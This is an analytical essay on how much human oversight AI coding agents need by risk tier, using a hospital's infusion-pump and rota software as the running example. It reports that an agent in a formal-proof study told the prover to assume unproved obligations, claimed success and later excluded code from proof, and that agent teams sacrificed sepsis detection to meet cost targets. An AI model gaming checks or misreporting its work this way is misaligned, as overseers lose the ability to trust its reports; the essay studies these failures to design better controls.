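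RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them live. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes that were less risky to begin with, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to it at random, so these ratios can't establish that skipping human review is safe. The figures do show that a company can sort changes this way thousands of times a day without an obvious rise in incidents.

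The risk score is a poor substitute for a severity tier, however. It mainly measures how likely a problem is, so an unlikely but lethal bug could get a good score. The score is also relative. By default, AI-written changes qualify only if they are among the safest 20%, and changes from trusted sources if they are among the safest 50%. If all the agents' work became riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the same share would still qualify. A hospital could use such a score to move a change up a tier, but not to override the answer to the harm question.

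Meta also avoids judging every change from scratch. Engineers can approve a fully specified mechanical edit once, and RADAR then accepts the resulting changes without an AI review of each one. Meta often judges work that involves a language model by its "runbook", a prepared set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. To qualify, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and a minimum number of changes that went live over the previous 60 days. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reversals, RADAR blocks only that one.

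### Lowering a tier over time

GAIE also takes account of a task's record. Kang allows a task to move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the bank's compliance staff. It moves to a higher tier immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation, an expansion of its scope or a new link to a strategic function. This asymmetry is reasonable because a month in too low a tier could do lasting damage, whereas too high a tier wastes some review time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly allows agents to be demoted faster than they are promoted, and suggests cooling-off periods so that an agent doesn't keep moving back and forth.

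Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence, though. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the highest failure rate that is still consistent with *n* trials and no failures:

highest rate = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

For 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and 20 trials, the result is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. An agent that broke 13.9% of its changes would have a one in 20 chance of getting through 20 without a failure. An agent that broke 5% would do so more than a third of the time. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small medical trial that a treatment is harmless because it harmed nobody.

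The same formula shows how long a more convincing record would take at the hospital, which makes four pump changes and twelve rota changes a day.

| Clean changes in a row | Highest failure rate still consistent | Time for the pumps | Time for the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 5 days | 2 days |
| 59 | 5% | 15 days | 5 days |
| 299 | 1% | 75 days | 25 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 2 years | 250 days |

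The figure of 59 is well known in manufacturing, where Jose (2023) describes it as the sample size that supports 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Even after 299 clean changes, the failure rate could still be 1%. For the rota, that would mean a faulty change about every eight days, which may be tolerable if the fault double-books a porter.

GAIE's rule is weaker than it looks in the table, because an agent that fails can start a new run. With a failure rate of 13.9%, an agent would need about 137 changes on average to get 20 clean ones in a row. At twelve rota changes a day, that would take less than two weeks. The team could prevent this by fixing the period in advance and counting every failure within it, as Meta does with its 60 days.

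The formula also assumes that every change has the same chance of failing and that failures are independent. Twenty spacing fixes provide almost no evidence about how the agent would handle a new database. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, and not counting evidence from one class toward another.

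Kang's other conditions help, particularly the approval by compliance staff, who can ask for a longer record. But the rejection rate is hard to interpret, because a low rate of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully (*The Digital Apprentice*, 2026). Kang's framework tracks how long reviewers spend on each change, which might help to tell the two apart. If careful reviewers reject 4% of the agent's changes to the rota, the task meets the rejection-rate condition. After a move to the low tier, nobody would reject the faulty changes, and roughly one would go live every two days.

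A more basic problem is that a clean record in a higher tier reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. If the reviewers catch every serious mistake, every deployment will be clean, however bad the agent is. Before removing the reviewers, the team needs to know what would have happened without them. It could have them record every fault they find and count each one as a failure, even though none went live. Testing the agent in an isolated copy of the system would also help, but the evidence has limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* compares such testing to paper trading, which can show that a strategy follows its rules without fully showing how it would cope with real markets and irreversible losses.

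In medical manufacturing, Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling guideline* lets suppliers validate an existing production process from its history, with the same minimum of 20 production runs. Unlike GAIE, it usually requires actual measurements rather than just pass/fail results, and if the process has changed, it counts only the runs after the change.

For a coding agent, a new model is surely a change of process. GAIE's reasons for raising a tier don't include a new model, so a task could keep a low tier that was based on an older model's results. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically if the results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The hospital could be stricter and restart the count of clean changes with every new model. If models arrive every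 few months, the pump work would never reach the 2,995 clean changes in the table.

A clean record also doesn't affect how much harm a failure could do. Credit approval is just as strategic after 20 clean deployments as before, and none of GAIE's seven rules takes a task's record into account. If someone ran the rules again, the task would return to the high tier. IEC 62304 avoids this contradiction by ignoring the software's record when setting the class.

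The hospital could move work from the middle tier to the low tier based on a good record, because failures in the low tier do little enough harm that the hospital can simply count them. A change in the high tier should move down only when its hazard changes. Jarmak and Meta set similar limits. Jarmak keeps a permanent minimum of human approval, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that target sensitive areas. The date library's hazard would change, for example, if the pump team kept its own copy that website and rota sessions couldn't alter. A fault in the shared version could then no longer reach a patient, so the shared library could leave the high tier.

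## What would each tier require, and would the extra work make code safer?

In the high tier, a person would approve written requirements before the agent wrote any code, every requirement would have a test, and a checker with little in common with the agent would examine the result. For a small critical function, the hospital could now also require a mathematical proof. Each of these duties catches faults that the others miss. But nobody seems to have published failure rates by class, so it is much less clear that software built under a stricter class fails less often.

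### A list of duties

Kang's framework, GAIE, lists eight kinds of evidence. Every tier requires six of them: a classification record, a trace of how the agent generated the code, security scans, test results, a monitoring record and automated anomaly detection. The remaining two are the reviewer's identity, which the low tier omits, and authorisation to deploy, which is automatic in the low tier but needs a person's signature in the other tiers.

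The high and middle tiers therefore have identical lists and differ mainly in timing. In the high tier, the agent stops before it generates anything, and a person approves or changes its approach. A person then reviews the evidence again before deployment. In the middle tier, a person only approves the deployment.

Kang's list is good for establishing who approved what, but is weaker on what the software was supposed to do, because it leaves out written requirements and links between requirements and tests. Medical manufacturers have to keep both. The table below combines the two lists into one scheme for the hospital, though no standard or regulator prescribes it.

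| Duty | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A short statement of the task | Written before the code | A person approves them before the agent starts | Medical practice, with Kang's early approval |
| Links from requirement to test | None | For each requirement that changes | For every requirement, and from all code back to a requirement | Medical practice |
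| Impact analysis | Automated list of software that relies on the changed code | A person reads the list | A person also records how each item could cause harm | Medical practice |
| Regression tests | Automated | Automated | Automated, and repeated on a real pump | Medical practice |
| Separate checker | Tests that the agent can't alter | A second agent or a person | A person, and a tool that doesn't depend on the agent's model | Kang, made stricter |
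| Approval | Automatic | A named person, before release | A named person, before coding and before release | Kang |
| Monitoring | Basic | Standard | Closer for the first 72 hours | Kang |
| Rollback | Automatic | Rehearsed | Rehearsed, with a plan for patients already affected | Neither |

Written requirements catch misunderstandings. When the hospital's agent tidies the function that converts a dose into a pumping rate, someone has to decide how to handle a rate that falls between two motor speeds. If nobody writes that decision down, the agent will make its own, and any tests it writes will probably confirm its choice.

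Linking requirements to tests can reveal requirements that nobody tested and code that nobody asked for. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains how developers check for both at the strictest aviation level. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If some code never runs during these tests, either the requirements are too vague or the code should not be there.

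Impact analysis would show a team that a change to the date-handling library affects the pumps. Regression testing repeats old tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Both duties matter a great deal for an agent that mostly modifies existing software. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and traced 192 of the 242 to changes manufacturers made after the first release.

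A separate checker may notice an assumption that the code's author never questioned. Kang has a different instance of the agent test the code, which provides some separation, but two instances of one model are likely to share many misconceptions. Approval makes a named person answerable for the release but doesn't ensure that they notice problems in it.

Monitoring and rollback deal with faults that all the other checks missed. They suit the website, where visitors would soon run into a broken page and staff could restore the old one. They are much weaker for the pumps, where a rare dosing fault could go unnoticed for years and rollback can't undo a wrong dose.

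### Proof in the high tier

A test checks a program on the inputs someone thought to try, while a formal proof covers every input. Formal proofs used to take far too much work for most software. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

Coding agents have made proof much cheaper. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes using OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that tools can analyse mathematically. The software included encryption routines and several programs for secure communication. A tool called GNATprove breaks the question of whether the code is correct into *proof obligations*, small mathematical statements such as "this index never runs past the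 end of the list", and tries to prove each one. The agent worked in a loop:

1. It wrote tests, working from a published standard or a description in plain language.
2. It wrote a specification of what each part of the program requires and guarantees.
3. It wrote the code, with annotations to help the prover.
4. It ran the tests and GNATprove.
5. It worked out whether each failed proof came from a real bug, a gap in the specification or a limit of the prover, then made a repair and tried again.

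Philipp supervised, chose between alternatives and watched for cheating, but wrote none of the code, specifications or proofs in this loop. The collection has about 78,000 lines of code. GNATprove proved all 49,280 of its obligations, and Philipp also ran 1,600 tests. About a tenth of the obligations (5,039) belong to one component that a human wrote, so the agents' work accounts for slightly less than the total.

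For most of the collection, including the newer encryption schemes and all the communication programs, GNATprove mainly proved the absence of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of the simpler encryption routines have the stronger guarantee that their code computes the right result. A pump program proved only to be free of run-time errors wouldn't crash from one, but it could still deliver the wrong dose.

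Several faults survived the proofs. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The first encrypted message failed when the program tried to communicate with OpenSSH, a widely used program written independently. In another case, the agent used a message encoding that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. The code passed the proofs and matched the official test values for that version. Only the test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

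The agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some obligations. It inserted a command that tells the prover to assume they are true, and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but the agent later excluded whole sections of code from the proof. A blanket ban on exclusions wasn't possible because some code, such as network handling, has to be outside the proof. A team that accepts "all obligations proved" as evidence should therefore ask what the agent assumed and what it left out.

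Wu and colleagues restrict the agent more tightly. People audit a sample of the safety rules, and the system then freezes the rules so that the agents writing the proofs can't edit them. Automatic checks reject any command that tells the prover to assume something. The system produced verified programs for all 220 tasks, but only 82 of 100 short scripts that use operating-system functions passed the researchers' separate security tests. Most of the 18 failures involved privileged access or programs running at the same time, which the frozen rules didn't fully cover. Preventing agents from weakening the rules therefore doesn't ensure that the rules are complete.

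These systems seem to work because of the prover's feedback. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE for Java, a much more common language than SPARK. With feedback from three verification tools, all 15 runs ended in verified code. None of 30 single attempts did, nor did any run in which the agent saw only compiler errors. The programs were small robot controllers of roughly 220 to 620 lines, and people had first written 23 to 81 requirements for each.

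The hospital's dose-conversion function is small and has a clear formula, so it would be a good candidate for proof. The high tier could require a proof that, for every prescription the pump accepts, the rate matches the formula and never exceeds a stated maximum. A pharmacist would have to check the formula and the maximum. If the specification treated a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, the proof could be valid and the pump would still give 2.2 times the correct dose.

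### What the cost figure for proof measures

Philipp estimates that supervision costs fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for comparable work, whereas supervising the agent took about six hours:

240 hours ÷ 6 hours = 40

Counting time spent on review and on the agent's instruction file brings the ratio down to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative.

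The ratio covers only human hours, although the agents' fees seem to have been small. Philipp reports 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees for FrodoKEM and two other projects combined. A bigger limitation is that the FrodoKEM proof covers only run-time errors. A hospital would want proof that the dose is right, and the study has no cost comparison for that stronger guarantee. It also leaves out the pharmacist's time. Even if the true saving were only fivefold, it would be realistic to require proof for a few hundred critical lines.

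### Agents checking other agents

A hospital short of reviewers might have agents review each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this did not reliably make teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made these goals impossible to meet together. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that caught 27 cases and treated nobody else would cost:

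(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three forms of review, in which dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager had to approve each piece of work. They tried each form with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

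The main reason for the gap between teams and single agents on this task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4.

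Making one of the eight coders a safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, helped more. This worked well with some models and unevenly with others. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. With both, teams returned to the single agent's level on the sepsis task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams came within a few points of the single agent for every model except one, which remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on that task.

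These results cover only Claude models. They also measure how agents traded safety against money, not how many coding mistakes the reviewers found, so a second agent could still help catch ordinary bugs in rota changes. But the hospital shouldn't assume that extra reviewers make up for having nobody in charge of the result. For high-tier work, it should name one person who is responsible for the behaviour of the whole pump, and any team of agents should have a safety lead that runs the complete pump software.

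Appointing a safety lead conflicts with limiting what each agent can change, because the lead in the experiment could change everything in the project. Another version, in which coders reported concerns to a manager who couldn't edit files, did not close the gap, so the ability to make repairs may matter. The hospital could appoint a separate lead for each system. The pump lead could then change all the pump software and nothing else, and its sessions would be in the high tier anyway.

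### How much speed would remain?

Kang estimates that GAIE would preserve about 91% of the speed of coding agents working without such oversight. The figure is a weighted average of assumptions, as Kang acknowledges, and involves no measurements. Kang's central case assumes that 70% of tasks are in the low tier and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in the middle tier and keep 85%, and 10% are in the high tier and keep 55%:

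0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91.1%

Kang's range of 84% to 97% comes from changing the shares and speeds together. The result depends heavily on the shares. An organisation with more critical software might have 40% of its tasks in the low tier, 30% in the middle and 30% in the high. With the same speeds, it would keep much less:

0.40 × 98% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.30 × 55% = 81.2%

The hospital's original forty changes a day would give about 90%. If the six changes to the appointment form moved to the high tier, the figure would fall to about 83%.

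The averaging method also makes the result look better than it should. Suppose no high-tier task were ever finished, so that its speed was zero. Kang's formula would still give 85.6%, even though a tenth of the work would never get done. If tasks are of equal size and follow one another, it makes more sense to add up the time they take:

speed kept = 1 ÷ (0.70/0.98 + 0.20/0.85 + 0.10/0.55) = 88.4%

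With the 40, 30 and 30 percent shares, this method gives 76.5%.

The assumed speed for the high tier is the least convincing number. If an agent needs ten minutes for a change, keeping 55% of its speed means finishing in about 18 minutes. That leaves eight minutes for a person to approve the approach, review the evidence and authorise deployment. The hospital allows an hour, which would reduce the agent's speed on such a change to 14% of its original level. Using 14% in the second formula lowers the overall result from 88.4% to about 61%.

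This may be too pessimistic, because an agent can start another task while it waits for a reviewer. But then reviewers' available hours limit output, and Kang's model leaves those out. A hospital would learn more by timing a few dozen real changes than by adjusting the percentages.

### Do stricter classes reduce failures?

Standards that grade software are based on the assumption that more rigorous work leads to fewer dangerous failures. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), McDermid discussed how much evidence could be found that risk varies with the level of rigour, and questioned some of the assumptions behind such standards. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that this evidence is hard to get because investigators struggle to identify software failures in accidents, companies treat their failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required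 failure rates are extremely low.

We can't tell from recall figures whether the extra work makes software safer. The FDA's count from the 1990s doesn't break recalls down by safety class, and it predates IEC 62304. Even a modern count by class would be hard to interpret, because a fault in class C software is more likely to hurt someone and so more likely to lead to a recall. Class C software could therefore have more recalls even if it had fewer faults.

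The most relevant comparison is with aviation, but it is a poor one. The standard DO-178B has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public data on defect rates at any level, but it cited an analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, that found no significant difference in anomalies between levels A and B.

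The analysis couldn't show what verification achieves, because most of the code hadn't yet been through the full verification process. Daniels, who led one of the teams that did the analysis, explains this in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety. Levels A and B are also nearly the same on paper. Rushby counts 66 objectives at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. The large drop is between C and D, but the teams examined neither level because analysing all the aircraft's software would have been too expensive.

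The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, while one written in SPARK had four. Different people wrote these programs for different purposes, so the gap can't be due to language alone. Still, the choice of method may matter more than the difference between two neighbouring levels.

The main argument in favour of graded rigour is aviation's safety record. Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, and thought the standard was probably part of the reason. Rushby also offers an explanation of how more checking could lower the failure rate. Call software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long people use it. Then:

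chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

Suppose one in 100 programs is imperfect, and an imperfect program fails once in 1,000 uses. The overall chance of failure is then one in 100,000 per use. If stricter work halves the share of imperfect programs, it also halves the overall chance of failure, even if nobody can measure that chance directly.

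Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, do not think a good safety record proves that the standard makes software safer, because careful developers might both follow the standard and build software that would have been safe without it. Several participants at their 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. The record has also worsened since then. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

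The software on those aircraft broadly did what its designers had specified. Daniels reports the same of most of the earlier computer-related airliner incidents in one collection, where the software correctly followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. The same kind of fault survived Philipp's proofs. This suggests that the hospital should spend much of its high-tier review hour on the requirements, with a nurse or pharmacist present, and not only on reading code.

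Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, gives a rare worked example of what one level achieved. It concerns the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, which link recommended methods to target failure rates. Bishop argues that this link has no technical basis. The example is a 200,000-line program built to the lowest level, SIL 1. Its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. If developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the worst possible failure rate after testing is:

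highest failure rate = faults remaining ÷ (2.718 × hours of testing)

After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. The target for SIL 1 was 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and the equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But Bishop thinks the true rate is at most about ten times better than the formula's, which would still miss the target. The system was safe enough only because safeguards outside the software limited the danger.

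Size was a large part of the problem. Bishop estimates that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, few enough to meet the target after sufficient testing. The same list of duties therefore doesn't always produce the same level of safety. If an agent writes eight times as much code under the same duties, about eight times as many faults will probably remain. The hospital should keep its pump software small, even when an agent could add features with little effort.

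### Who should get the scarce attention?

The Johner Institute warns that working to a lower class makes undetected software errors more likely, which is one reason it wants manufacturers to develop everything to class C. It offers no figures, but the claim is plausible because a team that skips unit tests will miss some of the faults those tests would have found.

The objection, as to any uniform rule, is that reviewers' time is scarce. Kang adds that concentrating their attention helps prevent approvals that are only for show. Both are reasons to ration reviewers' time, but not automated work.

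The hospital could therefore follow the Johner Institute's advice for all the work that can be automated, giving each of the forty daily changes requirements, linked tests and an automated impact analysis. This is more than the table requires for the low tier. Only human review, approvals and tests on real pumps would depend on the tier. The team would still have to make sure that nobody took the extra documents as evidence that a change had been examined more closely.

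### Evidence that costs nothing to produce

Extensive design documents are weaker evidence of care when an agent can write them in minutes. FORGE, for example, automatically links each requirement to the code and the proofs. These links help find gaps, but a complete set no longer shows that anyone thought about the requirements. Philipp found that some of the agent's comments didn't match its code, and warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption into both.

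Weaver and colleagues give the most weight to direct evidence that the software meets a safety goal, such as an analysis of how long a function can take to run. They treat records of who developed the software and how as supporting evidence, used to show that the direct evidence is sound. This ranking suits coding agents well because a test result from a real pump, or a message exchanged with someone else's program, is harder for an agent to produce by writing persuasively.

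The hospital could also test its checks by planting faults, since the paperwork for a change can look complete even when the checks miss an error. Wu and colleagues do something similar with their safety rules, which must accept three safe programs and reject three unsafe ones before use. The hospital could put a tenfold dosing error into an isolated copy of the pump software, or a wrong unit into the requirements, and see whether the tests and reviewers catch it.

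Planted faults could help answer McDermid's question. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software to level D, while another would verify it to C and then add the work for B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level contributes. Agents could now do much of that work, and a hospital could run a small version with its own tiers. Even a few dozen planted faults would show whether the high tier catches many more than the middle one.

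## Can a human check justify a lower tier?

A person's approval should rarely lower a tier. Approval makes harmful changes less frequent, but those that get through do just as much harm. In two recent experiments, programmers missed more than half of the faults they were shown. A check can justify a lower tier if someone has measured how well it works and staff can still undo the harm when it fails.

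If human approval counts as an external risk control, the hospital could move nearly all its agent's work to a lower tier, because a person could approve almost any change. The dosing function would start in the high tier because a mistake could kill a patient, then drop to the middle tier because a programmer reads each change. But the middle tier allows ten minutes of reading instead of an hour, so the hour-long review that justified the lower tier would no longer take place. Applying the same reasoning again would put the function in the low tier, where nobody reads the code.

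### What the medical rules accept

According to the Johner Institute, a user's check can lower the software's safety class in IEC 62304 practice if the manufacturer shows that the check works. The FDA's documentation level is set without considering such checks or any other risk controls.

In IEC 62304 practice, the user's check happens while the device is in use. For example, a nurse might compare the rate on the pump's screen with the prescription before each infusion. Code review is part of developing the software, and the safety class sets how much development work is required. If the hospital counted code review as an external safeguard, it would be using a requirement of the high tier to justify a lower one.

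Even the nurse's check works only if the mistake is visible. The nurse would catch a wrong rate on the screen, but not a conversion bug that displays the right rate and runs the motor too fast.

The FDA's guidance on production software has an example closer to someone reviewing an agent's work. A manufacturer uses a planning system that automatically orders materials and has them delivered to the right production step. If this feature fails, the wrong materials arrive and create a quality problem. But a qualified person checks the materials before they go into production and should reject the wrong ones, so the failure shouldn't foreseeably compromise safety. The manufacturer therefore rates the feature as an intermediate process risk, which the FDA treats as "not high", and matches its software checks to that risk.

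In the second version of the example, the software also checks the materials, and no qualified person does so first. A failure could now let the wrong material into a medical device. The manufacturer rates the feature as a high process risk and has to match its checks to the risk to patients. It has already tested the barcode scanners and the system that identifies materials, so only the work on ordering and delivery remains.

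Both versions have the same ordering task and differ only in the inspection. The FDA's list of generally high-risk functions follows the same logic. It includes software that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable, and software that adjusts a production process without human review.

The coding agent corresponds to the ordering feature, and its reviewer corresponds to the inspector. An agent that approves and releases its own changes matches the second version. The hospital could borrow this reasoning but not the guidance, which doesn't cover pump code. The analogy assumes that a reviewer can spot a bad change about as easily as an inspector can spot the wrong material. An inspector can compare a part with its label and specification, but a faulty line of code may look just like a correct one. The FDA's example assumes that the inspector will reject the wrong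 materials, and that assumption hasn't been justified for code reviewers.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

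Few of these failures came from skipping the check altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory test. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied test alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
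| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so a single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of fault.

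These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. A pump engineer with an hour to spend would probably do better. But each exercise involved a single function, and a real change can affect many files.

Checking a statement about the code may not be much easier than checking the code itself. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which state what must be true after a function has run. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both. This is a problem for a high tier that relies on people to approve requirements and specifications for proofs, although a pharmacist checking a dosing formula would know the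 subject better than these programmers knew their test functions.

Plain-language explanations didn't help the programmers overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. A reviewer might therefore do better to read the agent's change before its summary.

People also overlook problems they haven't been told to look for. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit someone else's profile. A similar fault in the hospital's appointment form could expose patients' records.

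*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), however, found that AI-generated code failed to build more often than human-written code, but that engineers reversed it slightly less often after release. This suggests that automated checks and reviewers together catch most fatal errors, though the study doesn't separate their effects. Engineers also reverse a change only when they notice a problem, so a rare dosing fault might not show up in these figures for years.

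### How much code nobody reads

*The Rollback Is the Product*, a blog post by paddo (2026), cites two company reports on what happens to AI-written code. One is *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros, which sells a platform for measuring engineering work. Using records from 22,000 developers, Faros compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most. Changes merged into the main code without review by a person or an agent rose by 31.3%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%.

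The first figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A 31.3% increase could take a share from 10% to about 13%, or from 40% to about 53%. If Faros counted changes instead of measuring their share, some of the rise would reflect the 16.2% increase in merged changes per developer. The second figure measures how long changes stay in the review stage, not how long anyone spends reading them. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes on their own, so the data mostly cover people using AI tools.

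The other report, *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), is a survey of 200 US managers by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. 94% of the managers rated AI-generated code above human-written code, 78% reported more production incidents, and 62% said their teams often or always shipped AI code without checking it line by line. These are managers' impressions, and a company that releases more code can have more incidents even if its code and reviews are as good as before.

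Neither report can show that skipping review caused the failures because, as paddo points out, neither links a reviewed change to its later failure. Faros reports correlations, and much else could have changed in those teams over two years. Faros' later article, *The AI code quality mirage*, says that incidents per change are no longer worsening at the earlier rate. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports another survey with similar limits, in which 300 engineering leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code was released before their teams fully understood it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools.

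Public records on GitHub, a site where developers share code, come from fewer interested parties but give no consistent answer either:

- Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 224 organisations with AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the rate fell below 30%.
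- Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent changes. The share ranged from 12.5% for the coding tool Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, though the sample is too small for a firm ranking.
- Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review at all for most AI-generated changes. Where there was a review, it came largely from other AI agents.

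A missing record doesn't prove that nobody checked the code, since a developer may have read it before submitting it. But reviewers seem to be commenting less per line. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Cleaner code could explain part of the fall, but some of it is probably because reviewers have too much to read.

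### What a check changes

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of those. The share of all changes that are harmful and still get through is:

2% × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

The hospital's agent makes four pump changes a day. The table shows how often a harmful change would pass at different detection rates, including the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured.

| Share of harmful changes caught | Share of all changes that are harmful and pass | How often at the hospital | Worst credible harm |
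|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Every 12 or 13 days | Death |
| 39% | 1.2% | Every 3 weeks | Death |
| 60% | 0.8% | Every month | Death |
| 95% | 0.1% | Every 8 months | Death |

Review is clearly worth having. But the last column never changes, so if severity alone determines the tier, the check can't lower it.

IEC 62304 practice can give credit for a human check because its classes also depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But a 60% detection rate would achieve very little for a lethal hazard. In the earlier example of a pump without a limiter, half of all infusions would be fatal if the software is assumed to fail. If a nurse caught 60% of the failures, one infusion in five would still be fatal. To meet the limit of one death per million infusions, the nurse would have to catch 99.9998% of the failures, which no person can do, though a mechanical limiter might.

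Harmful changes are probably harder to catch because they are rare. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. But if 2% of changes are harmful, a reviewer who reaches a harmful change will nearly always have just approved a sound one.

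False alarms would add to the pressure to approve. Suppose reviewers judged changes as accurately as Kaufman and Murali's programmers judged assertions. If 20 of 1,000 changes were harmful, they would reject about 10 of those and 255 of the 980 sound ones. About 96% of their rejections would be mistaken, and colleagues would soon stop taking them seriously. Real reviewers would presumably reject fewer changes, but they would probably also miss more harmful ones.

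### When a check should earn credit

Giving human checks no credit toward a lower tier would be too strict. When staff can undo a type of harm, the total harm depends largely on how often it happens, and a good check makes it happen less often. A hospital that gave no credit would also have less reason to improve its checks.

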